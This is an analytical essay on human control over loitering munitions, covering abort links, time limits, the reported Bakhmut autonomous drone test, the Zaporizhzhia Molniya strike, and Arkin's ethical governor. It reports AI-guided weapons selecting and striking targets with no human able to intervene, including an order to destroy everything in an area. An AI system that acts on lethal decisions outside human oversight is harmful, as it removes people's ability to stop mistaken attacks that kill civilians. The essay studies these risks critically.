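If an army's weapons stop when they lose contact, its enemy has a good reason to buy jammers. Better radios help, and AeroVironment advertises the one in its Switchblade 600 Block 2 as resilient. Designers can also make a weapon autonomous enough not to need a radio. Bode and Watts quote AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, as saying that more autonomy would reduce the effect of electronic countermeasures on the company's loitering missiles. Company officials have also said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". A Ukrainian officer said in 2022 that his country already ran operations without human intervention.

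IAI advertises Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, so it should still be able to find its way when those signals are jammed. That immunity doesn't guarantee that an operator can call off the attack, because the abort command arrives over the data link, and a weapon can navigate without receiving commands.

Partial jamming allows more human control than total jamming. CNAS estimated that a person could approve targets over a 56-kilobit-per-second connection, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. At that speed, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes about seven seconds to arrive. That is fast enough for an operator to approve a truck as a target while the drone circles, but too slow to notice a child running towards the truck during the dive. A weak link may therefore let the operator approve an attack but not call it off in time.

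### Time limits and self-destruction

A time limit like the thirty minutes in the valley still works if the radio fails. The battery or fuel tank also limits flight time, but often very loosely. A Switchblade 300 might fly for 15 minutes, while a Harop launched in the morning can still be circling in the afternoon, when both the operator and the battle may have changed. Setting a limit well below the maximum flight time therefore matters much more for long-endurance weapons.

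Range has a similar effect. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions that Bode and Watts studied have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. If a weapon could search everywhere within range, increasing its range tenfold would make the search area a hundred times larger, from about 79 to 7,900 square kilometres. The time limit and the boundary work best together, since a weapon with only a few minutes can't search much of a large area.

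A loitering munition that runs out of time before attacking can self-destruct or disarm. Self-destruction sets off the warhead in the air or on the ground. Disarming makes the fuze safe, which avoids an explosion but may leave a warhead where a civilian could find it. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a Switchblade that finds no target before its battery runs down can be destroyed in flight. The Army's 2022 requirements include a self-destruct command from the operator and automatic disarming after an abort. The command needs a working communications link, so a weapon that may lose contact also needs a timer.

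The requirements don't state how often any of these mechanisms may fail, but the law on landmines sets such limits. Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the UN convention on conventional weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10% of the time, the backup may fail at most 1% of the time.

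Engineers can test such a standard. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. An equivalent rule for loitering munitions might allow no more than one in a thousand to remain armed ten minutes after their time limit. Showing a failure rate that low with the same confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which is feasible for timers on a workbench but hardly for complete aircraft. A rule for aborts would be harder to write, because the failure rate depends on jamming, speed and the operator. It would have to specify those conditions, for example by requiring that 99% of abort commands sent five seconds before impact succeed under a stated level of jamming.

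### How much control an abort gives

An abort can only reduce the force of the attack under way, so it doesn't help if the first drone in the valley hits a launcher's cab and leaves its tubes working. Some weapons give the operator other controls too. Switchblade's operator can redirect it to another target, and Nichols said the operator of the 300 could also change its detonation height during flight. These controls affect where the force goes and how it spreads, and they need the same link as an abort.

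Calling off an attack also requires an operator to be watching it. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten dive together for 20 seconds, the operator has an average of 2 seconds for each, compared with 8 in the invented example. Bode and Watts warn that such attacks may overload operators, and point out that operators of small munitions often work under stress near the front line, unlike the calm people in the advertisements. An operator who trusts the software too much, as the Patriot crews did, may watch the whole dive without seeing any reason to intervene.

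Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control over cyber weapons on a scale that also suits loitering munitions. A weapon with no abort scores 0 for the ability to override it, and one whose abort needs a channel that may be unavailable scores 0.5. A separate score for time to intervene ranges from 0, when an action is irreversible as soon as it becomes visible, to 1, when hours remain. Harop would score about 0.5 for override and, during a dive, close to 0 for time. The weights that combine the scores are only illustrative, but scoring override and time separately is useful because an operator with a perfect radio link may still have too little time to use it.

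AeroVironment's patent also includes an automatic abort, in which the drone breaks off its dive when the image changes by more than a set amount, for instance because something has moved into view. This could save the child beside the truck, but drifting smoke could also trigger an abort, and an enemy might learn to trigger one on purpose. A higher threshold would prevent some of those false alarms, but the drone might then fail to abort for the child.

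The ability to abort can also change which attacks commanders approve. Nichols said Switchblade let troops in Afghanistan use firepower where the presence of civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. Civilians were probably safer if the troops would otherwise have fired a mortar round, which nobody can recall. But if the troops would otherwise not have attacked, the ability to abort made possible an attack near civilians, whose safety then depended on an operator seeing them at least four seconds before detonation.

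## Autonomous drones in Ukraine: the Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike

In two reported attacks in the war in Ukraine, no operator chose the final target or watched for a reason to stop the attack. In the first, Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, reportedly killing at least two soldiers. In the second, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The evidence for the second attack is much better, though parts of it are inference.

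### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

New Scientist disclosed the Bakhmut test on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head and co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. By his account, summarised in dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. Kokhanovskyy said that "whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead".

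The delay before the switch was a form of control, because a drone that can't attack for the first ten minutes is unlikely to kill the soldiers who launched it. How well this works depends on what triggers the switch. Covering that distance in ten minutes means flying at only 5 to 8 metres per second. If only a timer started the attack mode and the drones couldn't measure their position, a steady headwind of 3 metres per second would leave them 1.8 kilometres short, possibly over Ukrainian trenches. A switch triggered by measured position would avoid that error, although false navigation signals could still trigger it in the wrong place.

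The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A drone can attack only what its software recognises, so "everything" probably meant a few classes of object, such as people and vehicles. That is still far broader than the order in the valley, where the staff entered a description of one type of rocket launcher. The newsletter writer craigssmith explains in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the human in such an attack approves strikes on anything the machine identifies within a set area, instead of deciding about a specific person or vehicle.

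With an order that broad, the weapon can hardly depart from its commander's intent. If the commander wants everything in the area dead, a strike on a wounded man or on a soldier with his hands up carries out the order. The law of war forbids both strikes, but making the drone follow orders more reliably wouldn't prevent them.

### The number launched as a cap on force

If each drone carried one warhead and destroyed itself when it attacked, the soldiers who launched ten drones had limited the attack to ten warheads. This limit is about as reliable as a limit on force can be, because it doesn't depend on a radio link, recognition software or accurate navigation. However, a hit on an ammunition truck could still cause a bigger explosion than all ten warheads together.

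Within that limit, the drones determined where the force fell, as the four in the valley would. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian forces later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If three drones made those hits, the other seven missed, crashed, attacked the same objects or found nothing. Some of their warheads may have stayed live on the ground.

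Limiting the number of explosions doesn't limit deaths to the same number, because one warhead can kill several people. Ten drones might kill only a few people in a thinly held trench but dozens in a crowded market.

The limit also covers only one launch. A commander can order another ten drones an hour later, and she has less reason to refrain if the drones are cheap.

### How much rests on the manufacturer's account

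Nearly everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He makes drones, so he has an interest in saying they work. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

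The evidence for the deaths is weaker than the evidence that a test took place. Piloted drones could film bodies and a wrecked truck afterwards, but the footage wouldn't show which weapon was responsible, because artillery and ordinary drones were killing people along the same front.

The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it around mid-2024, whereas SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or either the date or the reference to a counteroffensive may be wrong.

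Autonomous attacks at that time were at least plausible. According to dev.ua, New Scientist also cited reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. Yet before the disclosure, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington concluded in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology wasn't ready. CSIS could easily have missed one unpublicised test. CSIS also notes that Ukraine's military uses "autonomous systems" to mean unmanned ones, so a Ukrainian source who mentions an autonomous drone may mean one that a pilot flies.

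Kokhanovskyy said the project had gone no further because of existing restrictions. Defence industry sources told New Scientist that the Ukrainian government forbids using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy soldiers. The reported ban seems to cover people but not vehicles, although a moving truck normally has a driver.

### The strike on 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone, a small plywood aeroplane with a range of up to 40 kilometres. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukraine can detect and jam. The AI version uses only a camera and a computer. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said on 3 July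 that Russia had begun using the AI version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. He warned that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer save people.

Three days later, one of these drones exploded by a filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, published in August, that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to them, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a specific filling station. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, held terrain images that the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. Near the station, the software was supposed to pick the final target, such as a propane tank.

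The drone did not reach a tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the victims. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

In the first official account, reported in Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the regional governor said on the day of the attack that a drone had struck the station's grounds and damaged cars, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The governor didn't mention AI, and the claim that the drone was autonomous rests on later examination of wreckage.

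### What investigators read and what they inferred

Ukrainian officials say that the computer's memory was unencrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images and the code. The code contained templates of targets that the software had learned to recognise, and dev.ua reports that these included propane tanks. Investigators reconstructed the drone's flight from the hardware and the data.

| Finding | Basis | How direct the evidence is |
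|---|---|---|
| Some Molniyas carried a Jetson Orin | Reporters photographed two, and Nvidia recognised the model | Outsiders confirmed it |
| The drones had no control antenna | Wreckage | Investigators saw it |
| The software could recognise propane tanks | Code on a module | Ukrainian experts read it |
| Nobody steered the drone after launch | No antenna, no radio signals, a computer on board | A strong inference |
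| The drone had picked a propane tank on 6 July | The code, and the station it was flying towards | A weaker inference |

Meduza points out that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The two wrecks that reporters photographed came from other drones. Ukrainian investigators say they also examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, and Meduza describes the unencrypted computer as coming from the drone that struck the city, but The Insider refers to modules from other Russian drones. There is therefore some doubt about whether the code came from the drone that killed the civilians or from others like it. Other drones from the same attacks are good evidence of how it probably worked, but testers often load different software on different aircraft.

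A missing antenna doesn't prove autonomy by itself. Beskrestnov told Euromaidan Press that Russia is also testing a Molniya that trails a glass fibre back to its operator. Such a drone would need no antenna and emit no radio signal, but a person would fly it all the way to the target. However, it would carry a spool of fibre, which investigators would almost certainly notice, and it would have little need for code that recognises propane tanks.

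The last inference in the table is the least secure. The target code shows what the drone could attack, but establishing what it was attacking would require a record of what the software detected in the final seconds of flight. The drone may have hit the building while following its programmed route, before the software had selected a target. In that case, the deaths resulted from a navigation fault, which could also happen with an old cruise missile, and not from the drone's ability to select targets.

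All the forensic work comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian crimes. A wholly invented account is unlikely, though, because Beskrestnov had described the new Molniya before anyone died, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its products. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

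### A propane tank as an aim point

Euromaidan Press reports that Russian units sometimes fit the Molniya with an anti-tank mine. The size of the drone's warhead was fixed before take-off, but the software could look for something that would add to the explosion.

As a rough example, consider a warhead containing 7 kilograms of TNT that hits a tank containing one tonne of propane. TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram, and burning propane releases about 46, so the tank holds more than 1,500 times as much energy as the warhead. The damage wouldn't grow nearly that much, because most of the gas would burn as a fire or drift away. Even so, the choice between hitting a tank and hitting an empty forecourt could matter much more than the size of the warhead.

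Limits on only the warhead's weight and the number of drones would not distinguish between those two attacks. Limiting the force also requires forbidding aim points that can release energy of their own, such as fuel tanks, chemical stores and parked ammunition trucks. The Molniya's designers did the reverse. They trained its software to look for propane tanks and left the drone to find one, so they had made a decision about force long before the flight.

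A larger release of energy doesn't always kill more people. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* reported that a drone attack on a Zaporizhzhia filling station in June 2026 set its liquefied gas tanks on fire and injured one employee. The July drone missed the tanks, but its warhead alone killed three people. Nobody has reported that the June drone was autonomous, but the comparison still shows how much the harm depends on who is near the explosion.

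It is debatable whether the July drone was selecting a target. If the target was the filling station, a person chose it and the software was to pick only an aim point within it, which makes the drone much like a homing missile with an unusually advanced seeker. If the target was a propane tank, the drone was to select it from a class of objects, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The Bakhmut quadcopters are more clearly autonomous weapons, because nobody had identified a particular soldier or truck before launch. For controlling force, this classification matters less than how much the possible results differ. At a filling station, they range from a hole in the tarmac to a large fire.

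### What the operators intended

Flying to a filling station was intentional. Russia has attacked such stations throughout 2026. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that the governor of Sumy region counted 13 attacks on stations there in June and said they were meant to disrupt logistics and communities' fuel supply. The oil company Ukrnafta (2026) said that Russian attacks had destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year.

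The drone therefore probably departed from its operators' intent only by exploding too early and in the wrong place, which did less damage than they wanted. It is unknown whether they wanted to kill customers, accepted that they would, or gave it no thought, but they attacked a civilian filling station in the afternoon, when people were likely to be there. It would be odd to call the deaths unintended just because the drone missed the tank.

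More accurate software might have killed more people, because at least eleven would have been close enough to be hurt if the drone had got round the building and hit the propane. Measures that keep a weapon within its commander's intent protect civilians only when the commander intends to spare them. In this case the operators had already put civilians in danger by choosing that target.

Human control does not make such attacks safe either. On 3 August, a strike on a Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region killed three people, including an emergency worker and his eight-year-old son, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). There is no report that an autonomous weapon was involved.

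Without an antenna, the drone gave its operators no way to change their minds after launch. A pilot watching the camera on 6 July might have seen the boy and turned away, or might have steered round the building and hit the tanks. Because there was no link to lose, the operators needed no instruction for lost contact. Only the defenders could still stop the drone, and they had to use force because jamming, the cheap way to stop an ordinary Molniya, had no link to disrupt. A few days after the strike, Euromaidan Press reported the first confirmed interception of an AI Molniya, by small interceptor drones over Zaporizhzhia.

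The number of drones launched had limited the force used at Bakhmut, and launching more of them also weakened that limit. Meduza reports that Russia sent the drones at Zaporizhzhia in successive large waves. Six drones can cause at most six explosions of their own, but if every wave has six drones, the explosions can continue until the supply runs out.

### How far full autonomy had spread by late 2026

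Most AI-equipped drones in this war still attack targets that a person has chosen. The operator marks a target on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone completes the dive even if the link fails. Kohanets described this feature on earlier Molniyas in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. Meduza reports that this kind of locking was the only large-scale use of machine vision until 2026, and that both armies are now experimenting with software that makes the final choice itself.

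According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Gwara Media (2026) reported that Russian forces attacked filling stations in Kharkiv the same month with another AI-driven drone, the V2U. Beskrestnov said an operator can send an AI drone in a given direction to look for the first warehouse. This leaves more to the software than the reported plan for Zaporizhzhia did, because the operator chooses neither the building nor the spot on it. Nothing in that instruction would make the drone pass over the first warehouse if it stored grain or had a hostel next door.

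It is hard to tell how many such drones Russia uses. Beskrestnov's "en masse" is vague, and reports from the same weeks describe the technology as experimental. Euromaidan Press reports up to ten Molniya launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia, counting all versions. If that rate held, the AI version could account for at most about 300 launches a month there, and probably far fewer.

Beskrestnov expects Russia to add AI to its Shahed drones next, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). That would greatly increase the level of force, because a Shahed carries a much bigger warhead than a Molniya and flies much farther. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The computer alone doesn't show that the missile selects its own targets, since it can also be used for navigation.

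### Ukraine's tests and the reasons for them

Ukraine is also expanding its use of AI guidance quickly. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, describes a trial of seven companies' guidance systems. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A company passed if it scored two hits in at most three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. It also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

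Passing this trial shows that a system can work, but not how often. A system that hits half the time has an even chance of scoring at least two hits in three attempts. The pass mark counted only hits. Drones didn't have to leave a civilian lorry alone or break off when somebody walked in front of the target vehicle, so the trial showed little about whether the systems could limit force.

The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. In October, Ukrainian soldiers said much the same in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* about drones that find, follow and destroy a target by themselves. However, Meduza cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, as saying that Ukraine has been testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

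These statements may be compatible. The ministry may be describing the weapons ordinary units use, while Fedorov may be describing a limited trial. Attacks on radars or parked equipment could also comply with the reported ban on AI attacks against soldiers. But "a human decides" can mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person approves the launch. The soldiers who launched the Bakhmut quadcopters also decided to strike whatever the drones would find.

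One of Fedorov's reasons for wanting more autonomy is the danger to drone operators. In July 2025, when he was digital minister, he told RBC-Ukraine, in *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, that Russia had formed a unit, Rubicon, to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, and that Ukraine wanted to move its operators away from the front. This is a good argument for remote control, but it supports autonomy only where remote control fails. His stated goal was for an operator to fly a battlefield drone from any city in the country, which requires a link to the drone.

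By June 2026, dev.ua reports, he was stressing that Russia would eventually learn to stop Ukraine's current medium-range attack drones, and that Ukraine would then need cheap ones that search for targets and destroy them. This argument is stronger because it applies where jamming has made remote control impossible, though jamming also prevents anyone from calling off a mistaken attack. Ukraine has a reason for care that Russia lacks because, as craigssmith observes, Ukrainian errors that kill civilians mostly kill Ukrainians.

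Fedorov also told the New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that have them, according to razomua.media. His aide Valeriya Ionan described a future front line without people, where robots fight each other. An order to destroy everything in an area would be much less dangerous there than near Bakhmut or in Zaporizhzhia. The nuclear comparison is less convincing. Nuclear weapons deter partly because few states can build them, whereas the computer in the Molniya costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it can't trace those sold through resellers.

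## The ethical governor: software that selects the weapon and the force

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack an armed robot's control system generates, blocks those that break a rule, and searches for a weapon and release position that would spare civilians. Its purpose is the opposite of that of the Zaporizhzhia drone's software, which the designers trained to find an aim point that would add to the explosion. An aircraft with a governor could choose between a missile and a 500-pound bomb in mid-flight without anybody approving the choice, whereas the soldiers near Bakhmut settled the size of every warhead before take-off.

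*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin's final report to the US Army, which paid for the work, calls the software an artificial "conscience". Slides from Tufts University quote a 2007 Army request for proposals that already mentioned "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention" and both lethal and non-lethal effects. Arkin published his full design in 2007. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Schneier quoted its conclusion that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

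### How the governor checks an attack

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a working prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. A proposed attack goes through five steps:

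1. The sensor software reports what it has detected and how certain it is. If the certainty is below a threshold that somebody set before the mission, the attack stops here, and the robot could move to get a better look.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission details into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where orders allow attacks).
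3. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
4. It checks the obligations. At least one has to apply, for example that the aircraft must attack enemy convoys.
5. It searches for a weapon and release position whose estimated harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

Each rule is a short logical formula with an explanation attached. For example, the prohibition protecting cultural property applies when the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the system permanently, while mission-specific rules last only for that mission.

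The fourth step makes the governor hold fire unless the orders require an attack, even if the attack would break no rule. This protects civilians only if the obligations are narrow. An order to destroy everything in an area, like the one near Bakhmut, would make almost every attack obligatory, and only the prohibitions could then stop one. One prohibition covers soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If the governor detects such a soldier, it blocks the attack and alerts friendly forces to take the soldier prisoner.

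### How it chooses a weapon

The search in the fifth step begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software tries every release position from which that weapon would work, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and structural damage from each of the others. It keeps the least harmful position. If the harm is still too great, it tries the next most effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it holds fire.

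Two sets of numbers control the result, and Arkin and colleagues made up both for the demonstration. The first describes the weapons:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

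The other set limits the collateral damage the software may accept for each target, based on the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. The software may accept no collateral damage at 1, low damage at 2, medium damage at 3 or 4, and high damage at 5.

Because the governor tries the strongest weapon first, it doesn't always find the least harmful attack. If the bomb stays within the limit, the search ends, and the software doesn't check whether a missile would have achieved the same objective with fewer deaths.

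### The two simulated attacks

In the first published simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. Its control system proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*).

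The second simulation tested the choice of force. The aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and it found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected a release position from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found and approved one from which the bomb would leave both buildings standing, though anyone in the taxi might die.

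A commander might have preferred the missiles. On the demonstration's figures, four Hellfires would have had a combined 59% chance of success, assuming the shots were independent, and each would have endangered civilians only within 20 feet. The bomb had a 90% chance of success but endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. The search rule chose the bomb as soon as its estimated harm was acceptable. The limit on acceptable harm is also a little unclear, because the paper rates the convoy's importance as relatively low in one passage and moderate in another. On the paper's own scale, that could raise the allowed damage from low to medium.

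These simulations, which used no real aircraft or weapons, showed that the software applied its rules to a correctly identified target. They didn't test whether a camera could recognise a cemetery, count the people in a block of flats or notice somebody walking towards the taxi.

### How an operator can overrule it

An operator can reverse the governor's output in either direction:

| Governor's output | Operator overrides? | Result |
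|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | Hold fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Hold fire |

An operator acting alone can override the system to stop an attack, and the command takes effect at once. To override it and permit a forbidden attack, the operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and then two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must enter codes. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that the message to the lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

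An override flips the governor's current output. This is hazardous because the governor repeats its checks continually. Suppose an operator presses the button to stop an attack just as the governor itself changes from "fire" to "hold". The override would turn "hold" back into "fire". The rule requiring two people should prevent this if the software applies it after each new check. A separate stop command that always means "hold" would be safer, as the confusion over two switches in the Patriot battery near Karbala suggests.

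Both overrides need a radio link. If jamming cuts it, the governor's last output stands until the governor changes it.

### An invented calculation

In this invented example, the software may attack only if the chance of success is at least 0.75 and the expected number of civilian deaths is no more than 1. If several options pass, it chooses the one with the fewest expected civilian deaths. If none passes, it holds fire.

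| Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths, as estimated | Expected deaths if the sensors saw one person in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 0.95 | 3 | 9 |
| Small missile | 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bomb exceeds the cap, so the software picks the missile. But if the sensors detected only one in three of the people present, the true figure for the missile is 1.2, which is above the cap. The software still fires because its calculation includes only the people the sensors detected.

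If the designers knew how many people the sensors miss, they could correct for it. Multiplying every count by three would make the software hold fire here. But a single multiplier would block too many attacks in an open field at noon and too few in a village at night, where sensors miss far more people.

The example also shows why the order of the search matters. Suppose the commander raises the cap to 3. The missile remains the choice, because it kills fewer people. The 2009 procedure would instead start with the bomb and release it, because it is within the cap. That would add 2.6 expected deaths and raise the chance of success by 0.15.

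An average can also hide a small chance of many deaths. An expected 0.4 deaths might mean a 40% chance of killing one person or a 1% chance of killing forty. A commander who would accept the first risk but not the second needs an additional limit on the chance of killing many people at once.

### What targeting staff already calculate

Armed forces already do much of this arithmetic. They use collateral damage estimation to predict how much a strike will harm civilians and their property. The US policy on the method, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), dates from the same year as Arkin's prototype. Human analysts still learn the method. A course syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) published in August lists casualty worksheets, a worksheet for analysing aim points and tables of effects radii, which show how far from an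 explosion each weapon may cause harm.

The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its own method "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". The estimate helps a person weigh the risk to civilians against the expected military advantage. The governor makes similar calculations but uses the result to permit or block the attack automatically, so it acts on errors that a sceptical officer might have questioned.

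The size of such errors is uncertain. Defense Daily reported that the US apparently did not check its predictions of civilian deaths against the actual numbers. Larry Lewis, who researches civilian casualties, told the newspaper that the two differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. Defense Daily also reported that better calibration could give commanders more freedom to strike when the method overestimates the harm.

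### Weighing deaths against military advantage

A computer can search well for the attack that harms the fewest people if its information is right. Proportionality also requires judging whether even that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, which has no agreed unit. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make this judgement.

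Arkin's prototype receives the target's importance as a number from 1 to 5 and looks up the harm allowed for that number in a table, so it doesn't have to compute military advantage. People make the value judgement when they write the table and rate the target.

The missing unit doesn't always matter. In the invented example, let V be the number of civilian deaths a planner would accept for certain success. Each option's score is its chance of success times V, minus its expected deaths. The missile beats holding fire if V is above 0.5, and the bomb beats the missile only if V is above about 17. Two planners who put V at 2 and 15 differ more than sevenfold in the deaths they would accept, but both would choose the missile. Such differences matter when the target is trivial or so important that a planner would accept many deaths to destroy it.

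A rating can also go out of date. The rating of the launchers in the valley might drop from 4 to 1 once the infantry have crossed, but a drone that has lost contact will keep using the 4. A designer could make the rating fall at a set time, though that works only if the infantry cross on schedule.

Human commanders have no unit of military advantage either, and they don't write down how much civilian harm they accept for a given advantage. The governor's table records this, so lawyers can inspect and criticise it before an attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law prescribes an analysis, which machines may one day do as well as people or better. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows machines to do it. Instead of doing this analysis, the prototype applies a decision that people made earlier with less information.

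### What the sensors miss

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies the situation correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their research. A governor relying on the Patriot computer's misclassification of the Tornado would have found a lawful target and no civilians nearby.

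Formal proof doesn't solve this problem. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a proof that an autonomous vehicle's software never carries out a plan it "knows" is unethical unless no ethical plan is available. This rules out a class of programming errors, but it covers only what is in the software's records. Because of this exception for cases with no ethical plan, a weapon should always have the option of holding fire, so that it never has to choose the least bad attack.

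Arkin replied to critics in 2010 that telling lawful from unlawful targets was difficult, but that robots might eventually do it better than soldiers. His better argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. If the battery that shot down the Tornado had had no crew and hadn't been protecting anyone else, it could have waited a few seconds longer and risked only equipment.

### When a cap becomes an allowance

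A limit on civilian deaths may encourage planners to treat every number below it as acceptable. The United States used such limits in its air war against the Islamic State. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that a "non-combatant value" of zero meant commanders could hit a target only if there was no chance of killing civilians. As the title indicates, the military later relaxed its rules. Raising one such number in a governor would permit more harm in every later attack, and no officer would be able to object to an individual attack.

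Caps also have defenders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that caps force the military to discuss in advance how many civilian casualties are acceptable. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects the claim that using caps is a war crime. The US military has since dropped them.

Arkin's answer is the principle of double intention, which he took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. It requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian harm, even if this requires some sacrifice, instead of merely tolerating harm that the rules allow. The 2009 search applies this principle when it compares release positions for one weapon, but not when it chooses a weapon, because it stops at the first one within the limit. An easy fix would be for the software to compare every weapon that is effective enough and choose the least harmful, as in the invented example.

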